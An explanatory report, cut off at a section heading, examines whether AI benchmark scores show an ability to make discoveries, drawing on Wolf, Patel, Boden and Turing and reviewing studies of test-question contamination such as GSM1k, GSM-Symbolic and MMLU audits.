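# Do AI benchmark scores measure the reproduction of human knowledge or the ability to produce new results?

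## Why a high test score may not show that a model can discover anything

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks work like a school exam. Their makers write hundreds or thousands of questions and an answer key, which contains the correct answers as far as the makers know them. A program gives each question to the model, compares the reply with the key and reports the share that match, so a model that matches 430 answers out of 500 scores 86%. The program can check multiple-choice or numerical answers mechanically, but a person or another model has to judge whether a longer answer agrees with the key.

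The models are mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The original body of writing contains nothing published after a certain date, called the training cutoff. It may include almost anything published earlier, from textbooks and research papers to the benchmark's own questions.

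A high score is some evidence that a model has a command of existing knowledge. Whether it is also evidence that the model could add to that knowledge is a separate question, and people argued about a version of it long before language models. To add to knowledge, a model has to produce a new result, meaning a correct finding that no person had recorded before. The clearest test is an open problem, a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. Because an open problem has no answer key, someone has to check the model's answer on its merits. In mathematics, specialists can read the proof, or a computer can check every step if the author writes it in the programming language Lean.

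### The good student

In *The Einstein AI model*, a March 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, drew on his own education to question whether high test scores show an ability to discover anything. He was a straight-A student who entered a leading French engineering school and then won a place at MIT for his doctorate. Exams were easy for him because he could tell where the examiners were heading and guess their questions beforehand. When he began research, he was shocked to find that his colleagues had interesting ideas but he could not invent anything that was not already in a book, apart from rather useless variations on known theories. He also had trouble doubting what he had learned.

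People tend to imagine Newton or Einstein as a good student, only much better. Wolf thinks this leaves out the most important skill in science, which is to ask the right question and to challenge what one has been taught. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, which contradicted nearly everything that counted as knowledge at the time. Biologists had long regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

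Wolf thinks AI tests reward what he was good at in school, which was answering questions whose answers were already known. He names Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two collections of very difficult questions, written mostly by people with doctorates, each with a definite answer that its author knows. He calls the models' output "manifold filling", meaning that it fills gaps between things people already know, roughly as one might estimate how far a metal bar stretches at 30 degrees from measurements at 20 and 40. He was disputing a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" unless the way models are trained changed.

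Wolf's evidence is thin. It consists of his own memories and a handful of famous scientists, with no count of the famous scientists who did well at school. His memories are also subject to a selection effect. Everybody in a doctoral programme at MIT has excellent grades, so Wolf would have seen little connection there between grades and inventiveness, even if exam skill and research skill go together in the general population. This weakens his claim about people but supports his conclusion about AI, because when all the leading models have excellent scores, the scores do not show which of them can do research.

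### A question from 2023 and its answer

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised practically all human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice that two substances cause the same symptom and see a cure in it.

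The premise no longer holds, because in 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, an old guess about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) listed, among old prophecies that had come true, AI solving Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. Patel had already accepted the point in June, in *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a conversation with the maker of the mathematical video channel 3Blue1Brown. He described the counterexample as an example of what he had asked for, and admitted to "totally moving the goalpost" by asking for something harder. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers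 within a couple of years.

Amodei answered in 2023 that models showed an ordinary sort of creativity and knew a great deal but were not yet skilled enough to put the pieces together, though he thought they were close. In February 2025, *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the question and reported that Patel had received no good answers. Models passed hard examinations throughout this period without making discoveries that satisfied Patel, which is strong evidence that high marks alone do not show whether a model can make discoveries. Sanderson had guessed as much in 2023. When Patel asked him whether a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to general intelligence, he replied that it would turn out to be one more benchmark.

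### Leaked questions, the answer key and the skill of asking

Doubts about test scores often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One complaint is that scores are too high because the models have seen the questions. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close copies, which lets the model recall an answer that the examiners wanted it to work out. This complaint applies to a particular model and a particular test. Investigators can check for contamination by searching the training text for copies or by comparing results on old and new questions. Test-makers can prevent most of it by writing new questions and keeping them private.

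Even with new questions, a test scored against an answer key measures agreement with the people who wrote the key, so it cannot give credit for knowing more than they did. Suppose the makers of a 500-question test got 15 answers wrong. A model that reasoned without error would score 97%, and a model with exactly the makers' misconceptions would score 100%. This limit differs from saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the top that a test no longer tells them apart. Saturation sets in as models improve, and harder questions relieve it for a while, but the limit exists from the day the makers write the key. Under it, a model capable of discovery could get the same full marks as one that had only memorized known answers. The limit applies only to tests with a key. Someone who asks a model for the factors of a huge number can check the reply by multiplying them together,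 so this kind of scoring can reward a result that nobody had.

Wolf argues that answering a question is a different skill from finding one worth asking. Nolan's *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* (2025) reports his view that asking is the hard part and that the answer is often obvious afterwards. He explained that models aim at the most likely continuation, whereas great discoveries were seldom the likely next step. Patel gives a different reason to expect a gap between test scores and the ability to discover. Benchmarks and training exercises both consist of a task and a way of scoring it, so whatever is hard to score is also hard to train for with current methods. Sanderson doubts that anyone will ever write a benchmark for good conjectures. If a company announces that its model has disproved a famous conjecture, everyone can see whether it succeeded, but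 announcing that the model has thought of a really good conjecture would not have the same effect.

A test that counted solved problems would have ranked Évariste Galois behind Niels Henrik Abel, who had already proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois worked on the same equations a few years later and developed the beginnings of a theory of symmetry that mathematicians now call group theory. As Sanderson tells it, the academy rejected his papers, which were not very coherent. About twenty years after Galois died, Joseph Liouville saw promise in his notes, and roughly twenty years after that, Camille Jordan turned them into something like the modern theory.

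Physics has a similar case, which is Wolf's favourite. Before Einstein published special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz had explained the same puzzling experiments by keeping the ether, the supposed medium for light, and proposing that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, the two theories at first accounted for the known data about equally well, but Einstein's later proved far more fruitful. A test in 1905 that graded the theories against established measurements would have given them about the same score.

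### Four grades of novelty

People use "discovery" for achievements of very different sizes, and much of the disagreement comes from having different ones in mind. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden developed terms for telling them apart well before language models. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable, and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically new) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before, and H-creative (historically new) if no one has had it before.

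A test with an answer key can show, at most, that a model worked out an answer it had never seen. That answer is new to the model, but this report counts a result as new only if no one has found it before.

Boden also described three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity explores what is possible within an accepted style of thinking without changing its rules. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, allowing ideas that were impossible before. These three kinds, with plain lookup added below them, roughly match four grades of what a model might do.

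| Grade | What the model does | Nearest of Boden's kinds | A human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Produces an answer that already exists, from memory or by searching the literature | None | Looking up the boiling point of benzene |
| Recombination | Reaches an answer by putting known facts or methods together, whether or not anyone has done so before | Combinational | William Harvey's picture of the heart as a pump |
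| New construction | Builds an object or argument that nobody had built, within a field's accepted rules | Exploratory | A chemist's design for a new molecule of a familiar type |
| New question or theory | Changes what people in a field ask, or the rules by which they reason | Transformational | Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, when chemists took organic molecules to be open strings |

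Boden says there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial. The table is also not a ranking of worth. Most of what professional scientists do is exploration, and Boden notes that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

Boden also described an early case of programs that did well on questions with known answers. From the 1970s on, the BACON family of programs derived Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the sort of data that scientists had collected centuries before. Their programmers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Boden said the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions", and that the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether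 there were any mathematical patterns in nature. Wolf made the same argument sixteen years later. Boden's forecast that combination would be the hardest kind of creativity for AI has held up less well. She reasoned that programs lacked the rich store of general knowledge people use to pick out interesting combinations, but language models have since acquired a store of that sort.

In a postscript, Wolf discussed "move 37", a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. He called it a straight-A answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and said an Einstein of Go would have invented the game. He predicted that AI would soon write at least one formal proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said such proofs would not count as paradigm shifts.

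So the proofs of 2026 do not contradict Wolf on that point. They do count against another part of the same essay, where he says that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts and gives exam-like training as one of the reasons. The postscript also makes his distinction less clear. Wolf says there that discovering links between unrelated fields of mathematics would qualify if the links opened up a new area of research, but on Boden's scheme, finding links is at least partly recombination.

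Aaronson is impatient with critics who say "wake me up when AI does X" and then pick another X once it has. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have taken machine solutions to Millennium problems as the signal to panic. Wolf doesn't shift his standard in this way, because he has put it in writing, but it is very high. He estimates that paradigm shifts come once or twice a year across all of science, so nearly every working scientist falls below it. Boden repeats a warning from the AI pioneer Seymour Papert about "the superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest human minds. A model that never had an idea on the level of Einstein's could still make the kind of discoveries that journals routinely publish.

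### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She still thought it could produce new results. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, and she hoped it would produce numerical values that people had found practically impossible to calculate.

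Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One version of her objection is that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. He thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do.

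That reply is weak by itself. *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* objects that Lovelace wrote about originating and Turing changed the subject to surprise. Someone who adds up a bill carelessly will be surprised by the total on the till, even though the till hasn't originated anything.

Turing argued that people believe machines cannot surprise us because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Working out consequences has merit because they are not obvious. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, yet mathematicians have spent centuries finding out what follows from them. Every theorem that people have proved was "already contained" in what they knew, so describing a model's theorem this way doesn't distinguish it from theirs.

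Turing left the question open. Later in the paper, he compared minds to an atomic pile, in which the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. He thought most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. An examination can hardly be used to find out, because it ends with the first reply, before any further ideas could follow from it.

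### Avocado toast and daydreams

The writer Andy Masley thinks the claim that AI cannot create new knowledge is obviously wrong. As a counterexample, he asked the language model Claude how many orders of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was roughly half a billion. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, and Masley now had a belief that seemed true, came with sources, and had probably never occurred to anyone before. Two web searches and a division would have produced the same answer, which illustrates his point that recombining existing information easily yields new knowledge.

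Masley is right, and his example shows how easily something can count as "new knowledge". Nobody knew the price of the station in toast because nobody had wanted to know it. An open problem is a better test because capable people wanted the answer, looked for it and failed to find it. Masley also concedes more than his tone suggests. He suspects that his opponents mean new concepts, and finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them. Of the four grades, he defends recombination but leaves it in doubt whether a model could produce a new theory.

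*LLM Daydreaming*, by the essayist Gwern, approaches Patel's puzzle differently. It starts from the premise that language models had yet to make a genuine breakthrough. That premise, like Patel's, is now out of date, but Gwern's diagnosis does not depend on it. A chatbot receives a prompt, does the task and stops. It does not learn from what it has just done, and nothing makes it look for connections that nobody asked about. But people go on thinking in the background, and occasionally they have an idea unrelated to what they were doing.

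Gwern sketched a procedure that would supply the missing activity. A program draws two items at random from a store of knowledge, and a model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious. A second model judges the results and rejects nearly all of them. Those that survive go back into the store, where they can be combined with other items. The procedure relies on judging an idea being easier than having one. It would be expensive because almost all pairs are worthless. Gwern guessed that it might cost up to twenty times the ordinary amount and doubted that many customers would pay that for an occasional insight.

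If Gwern is right, models had made no discoveries by 2025 partly because of how people used them. The blogger who repeated Patel's question at Marginal Revolution had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made the connections and "we just haven't asked them", but found this less clear by 2025. We cannot tell from exam scores whether a model is unable to find connections or has never been set to look for them, because an exam always gives the model a question to answer.

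### How much a score should change one's mind

A small calculation with invented figures illustrates the difference between an exam result and a solved problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models can produce new results. The prior, meaning the probability we should assign before seeing any evidence, is then 10% that a model picked at random has this ability.

Suppose the models take an exam with a published answer key. A model with the ability has a 0.95 probability of scoring above 90%, and a model without it has a 0.90 probability, since recall and practice are enough for most of the questions. Then 95 of the 100 able models score above 90%, and so do 810 of the other 900. The able models make up 95 of these 905 high scorers, or about 10.5%. This revised probability, called the posterior, is half a percentage point higher than the 10% before the exam.

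Suppose the same 1,000 models attempt a problem with no published solution, and that an able model solves it with probability 0.30 and a model without the ability with probability 0.01, by luck or because the problem was easier than it looked. On average, 30 of the 100 able models and 9 of the other 900 will succeed, so the posterior probability that a successful model is able is 30/39, or about 77%.

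In general the posterior is

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E \mid D)\,P(D) + P(E \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

where D stands for "the model can discover" and E for the evidence. What does the work is the ratio of the two probabilities of E. For the exam it is 0.95 to 0.90, barely above one; for the unpublished problem it is thirty. The difficulty of the questions does not appear in the formula at all. A fiendish exam that crammers pass almost as often as discoverers is poor evidence, and a modest problem that only discoverers solve is good evidence.

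Failing the exam lowers the chance that a model is able more than failing the unpublished problem does. If a model scores below 90% on the exam, that chance drops from 10% to about 5%, because only 5 able models score that low, compared with 90 of the others. If it fails on the unpublished problem, the chance drops only to about 7%, because most able models fail on it too. With these figures, the exam is more useful for ruling models out than for picking discoverers, and failing to solve one problem is weak evidence against a model.

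The 77% depends heavily on the assumption that a model unable to make discoveries has only a 0.01 chance of success. Suppose that an old journal contains the solution, unknown to the people who set the problem, and that such a model has a 0.15 chance of recalling it or finding it by a search. Then 135 of these models succeed alongside the 30 able ones, and the posterior falls to about 18%. The proof is still correct, but to know whether it is evidence of an ability to discover, someone has to search the older literature as carefully as they check the proof.

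## School and college test questions that models had already seen

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains 7,473 arithmetic word problems for training models and another 1,319 for testing them, all written at a schoolchild's level. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy, marketing and professional law. Anyone can download both tests from the web, answers included. Developers collect much of their training text there, so many models had probably been trained on the questions before anyone tested them.

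### How questions reach the training data

Models see test questions most directly when the programs that gather web pages for training pick up the files in which test-makers published them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, discuss it on forums and build further datasets from it, so a developer who blocks the original page still collects the questions elsewhere. It cites an audit of Meta's Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU.

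Developers try to filter out such copies but don't always succeed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

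Reworded test questions also enter training data through online discussion. For example, a teacher might rewrite a question about James and his letters to be about Maria and her postcards, leaving the solution the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions among the sources, along with the question-and-answer collections that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Some developers may also include test questions deliberately to raise their models' rankings.

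Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording is different. For example, one problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, requires a function that flattens a list of lists, and Olmo's training data contained a differently written function that did the same job. The team found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. Such duplicates can arise without anyone leaking the test, because programmers often flatten lists and some would have posted such a function even if MBPP had never existed.

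Developers also train models on exercises and solutions written by other models, and this synthetic data can contain material from a test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspected this of the model Math-Shepherd in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Math-Shepherd's developers used synthetic data to train a second model that graded each step of its solutions. The grading may have passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems even if the problems themselves never appeared in the training data.

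### Looking for traces

Investigators who have the training data can search it for word sequences from the test. A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags any training document that shares a run. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and for GPT-4 it searched for matching stretches of 50 characters. Changing a few words defeats the search, and so does translation (*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, 2026). Spiesberger and colleagues ran several companies' published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

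Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model itself for signs that it has seen a question. In a completion test, the investigator gives the model the beginning of a test question and checks whether it continues with the exact wording. For a multiple-choice question, the investigator can instead hide a wrong option and ask the model to supply it. Reciting a long and unusual passage is strong evidence of exposure, but models can rarely recite text that appeared only once in their training data. A model can also fail a completion test because it failed to follow the instruction, or pass because the missing words were easy to guess. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tried a recitation test on 11 open models with known training data. The test scored 0.73 at separating seen from unseen collections of text, on a scale where 0.5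 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Comparing different orders of the questions avoids the problem of lucky guesses. Suppose that a test's questions appear in the published file in no particular order. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so an investigator can record the probability of the whole list in its published order and in 999 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a one in a thousand chance of scoring highest. Oren and colleagues published this method in 2024, and Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that it gives an exact guarantee about false alarms. However, it needs the model's probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. It would also miss a model that was trained on the questions only as scattered forum posts, because its training data would not have included the published order.

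Testing a model on reworded questions requires only access to the model. If it answers correctly only because it has seen the exact wording, its score should fall when the wording changes. But a reworded question may be harder or less clear than the original, in which case a model that had never seen the test would also score lower.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing detectors on models that, like commercial chatbots, had gone through several stages of training after the main one. The detectors succeeded in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%.

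An investigator can avoid searching for traces of the original test by writing a new one of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on both. Writing a closely matched test takes a lot of work, and the comparison becomes less reliable the more the two tests differ in difficulty. Using only questions published after the model's training cutoff gives similar protection.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin

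Zhang and colleagues, of the data company Scale AI, made such a twin for GSM8K in 2024. They hired writers and forbade them to use language models. For each new problem, the writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write one with the same number of steps. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would give a total profit of $24. The answer is $44. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks, and the team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size. The project cost about $180,000. The team kept the problems private and promised to release them by June 2025 or once three independent open models reached 95%, whichever came first.

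They also checked whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. If anything, the new test was slightly easier, so harder problems do not explain why a model did worse on it.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
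|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat lost 8 points, the most of any model in the study. The strongest models of the time lost almost nothing, and some did better on the new problems. On tests of this length, chance alone shifts the difference between two scores around 90% by about a point, so it could easily account for GPT-4o's difference of 0.2 points. Even the models that lost most could do arithmetic, since Math-Shepherd solved three quarters of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

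The figures for single models can change with the worked examples placed before the questions. With different examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop in score shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7. A more reliable finding is that nearly all the models in certain families, such as Microsoft's Phi and most of those from the French company Mistral, did better on the old test than on the new one.

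Memorised questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more on the new test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models' scores barely fell. Math-Shepherd's score fell a great deal, although it assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also collect training material that resembles a benchmark, or try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Either practice raises the score even if the model has never seen a test question.

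The

strong models' scores may not have dropped because their makers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for its largest model alone.

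A twin test such as GSM1k is good at detecting memorised questions but much worse at detecting heavy practice on one narrow type of question. In later work, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. It did not rise on a separate test built from detective stories, but Olmo scored close to chance on that test, so the comparison is weak. When they mixed in reworded copies at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. A newly written twin of MuSR would probably have shown the same gain, so comparing the old and new scores would have revealed no problem.

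### GSM-Symbolic, the same problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, used an easier way to make new questions. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions. In James's problem, for example, it might have replaced James with Sara and used four pages and three friends.

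For 21 of 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was in the upper part of that model's range of scores on the variants. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87.0% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the variants, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect.

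Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one explanation, but their evidence for it is weaker than GSM1k's. The variants had somewhat larger answers, with more three-digit numbers. There were only 100 original questions, so a score of 87% on them has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way. In an appendix, they concede that the losses are not significant under another statistical test, which some researchers consider more suitable.

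The study became better known for a different experiment, which added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on questions of this kind. The result concerns distraction, since a model can make this mistake whether or not it has seen the original problem. The study's hypothesis that language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning has held up less well than its method, since models have gone on to solve open problems.

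### What a leak does to a score

A simple formula separates the size of a leak from its effect. Let c be the share of test items that the model has seen, m its accuracy on those items and g its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{observed score} = c\,m + (1-c)\,g$$

Suppose a model has seen 30% of a test's questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the others. Its score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.775, or 77.5%, which is 7.5 points above the 70% it would get on a test with no questions it had seen. In general, the inflation is c(m − g), where c is the share of questions the model has seen, m is its accuracy on those questions, and g is its accuracy on the others.

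The inflation depends as much on the gap between m and g as on the size of the leak. If a better model with the same leak gets 93% of the unseen questions right, the inflation is 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6 points. Even if that model had seen the entire test, the leak would add only 2 points. GPT-4o scored about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, which is good evidence that its GSM8K score was barely inflated, but hardly any evidence that it had not seen GSM8K.

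The formula treats g as the model's true ability, which is correct only under two conditions. First, the seen questions must be no easier than the others, but popular textbook questions are probably both easier and more widely copied. Second, the leak must not change the model's accuracy on the unseen questions, but the MuSR experiment showed that a leak can raise it.

### Three experiments on MMLU

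In March 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar reported three experiments on MMLU with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

They first searched the web for nine questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, using the first 150 characters of each question as the query. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Overall, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, with 18.1% in science and technology and 10.3% in the humanities. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject at 66.7%, but that is six questions out of nine.

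Finding a question on the web doesn't show whether it was in a model's training data or how it affected the score. Reddy M and Karmakar give an "estimated performance gain" of 4 points, but they calculated it by multiplying the accuracy (74%) by the share of contaminated questions (13.8%) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. By the formula above, a gain of 4 points would mean that the models got about 99% of the contaminated questions and 70% of the rest right, but the experiment didn't measure either figure.

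In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways. The reworded version used different words, and the indirect version also replaced key names with descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect version. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on either version and rose 8.9 points on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them.

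The averages are uncertain because the subject-level results give 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%, so the drop on indirect questions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, which the authors interpret as consistent with the web search. But they classed law as a professional subject and ethics as part of the humanities, and both groups had below-average contamination in that search. Indirect wording may simply make legal and moral questions harder to follow.

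In the third experiment, a completion test on the 513 questions, the models had to supply a hidden wrong option or a word missing from the question. They reproduced the wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, matched at least half of its words in 45.8%, and supplied the missing word in 47.4%. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if the model either matched at least half of the wrong option's words or supplied the missing word, which gave a rate of 72.5%.

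That figure is far too high to be a rate of contamination. The baseline for the missing-word results was the chance of drawing the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%, but a competent reader can often fill in a missing word from context. Wrong options also often share half their words with the other options, which makes the missing word easier to guess. The 14.2% is better evidence of contamination, though even there some options, such as the next number in a series, are easy to guess.

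DeepSeek-R1's results look like a fault in the experiment. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It never supplied the exact missing word, while each of the other five models did so at least half the time. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that DeepSeek-R1 had stored the ideas of the test without the wording. A simpler possibility is that their program did not parse the model's replies correctly.

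### Newer measurements

Lau and colleagues tested five newer models in November 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using their own method. They give a model the beginning of a passage and have it predict the next word, then repeat this with extracts from three similar passages placed in front. The extra text usually helps with a passage the model has never seen, but tends to disrupt its recall of a memorised one. The contamination score is based on how often predictions improve or get worse. On the 11 open models with known training data, the score separated seen from unseen collections almost perfectly, at 0.95 on the scale where recitation scored 0.73.

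On all five newer models, MMLU scored no higher than collections of text from 2026 that the models had probably not seen. The models may still have seen MMLU, because the method counts changed predictions, and Lau and colleagues think that strong models predict a text like MMLU so well unaided that few predictions are left to change. This kind of test therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Lau and colleagues also call the results for the two Claude models unreliable, because those models mostly answered as if in conversation instead of continuing the passage, and so produced the right word only about 1% of the time.

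In September 2026, Singh deliberately leaked questions to models and measured the effect. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in, and kept a private record of the correct values, which nobody could work out from the tasks. He then trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. The copy that had not seen an answer was right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answer in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

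Almost the whole gain remained when he reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and some of it remained when he changed their structure (2.8 to 5.6). A model can therefore pass a rewording test even if part of its score comes from a leak. Even after seeing each training record 32 times, the copies in Singh's experiments got at most 36% of those tasks right, so m was far below 95% there. These figures do not apply to MMLU, where a model may have learned an answer from an ordinary textbook.

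### Answers without the computation

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a different concern about leaks in *ReplicationBench* because they built the test from published research. It has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, and a model that can write and run programs has to reproduce each result from the original data. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). The team removed the results from the copies of the papers they gave the models, but the originals might have been in the models' training data.

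To check this, the researchers took away the models' tools for running programs and required a best guess for every task. The models still answered between 1.8% (GPT-5) and 8.3% (OpenAI's o3) of the tasks correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score with tools, 22%, and got about 5% without them. o3 scored only 16% with tools, so its score without them was about half as high.

Some of those answers may not have come from memory, because a model can sometimes reach a good estimate by reasoning. The check can also miss leaks, and Ye and colleagues warn that it does not put an upper limit on contamination. For example, a model with tools might have memorized part of a result and keep adjusting its program until the output resembles it. Even so, the check takes few resources, needs no training data or probabilities, and works for any test whose answers require more computation than a model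 can do unaided. It cannot be used for MMLU, which is meant to test knowledge the model has already learned.

If some combination of these methods worked perfectly, c would be zero and the formula would reduce to g, the accuracy on questions the model had not seen. But hired writers had solved every problem in GSM1k before a model tried it, and astronomers had published every result in ReplicationBench. Wolf's complaint about questions with known answers therefore applies just as much to a test that has not leaked.

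## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath: hard exams whose answers are known

Once the best models answered more than 90% of MMLU's questions correctly, test-makers began writing questions that models could not answer. Two of the resulting exams are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers most academic subjects, and FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics. Specialists wrote the questions and answers for both, so neither contains an open problem.

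### Questions that models had failed

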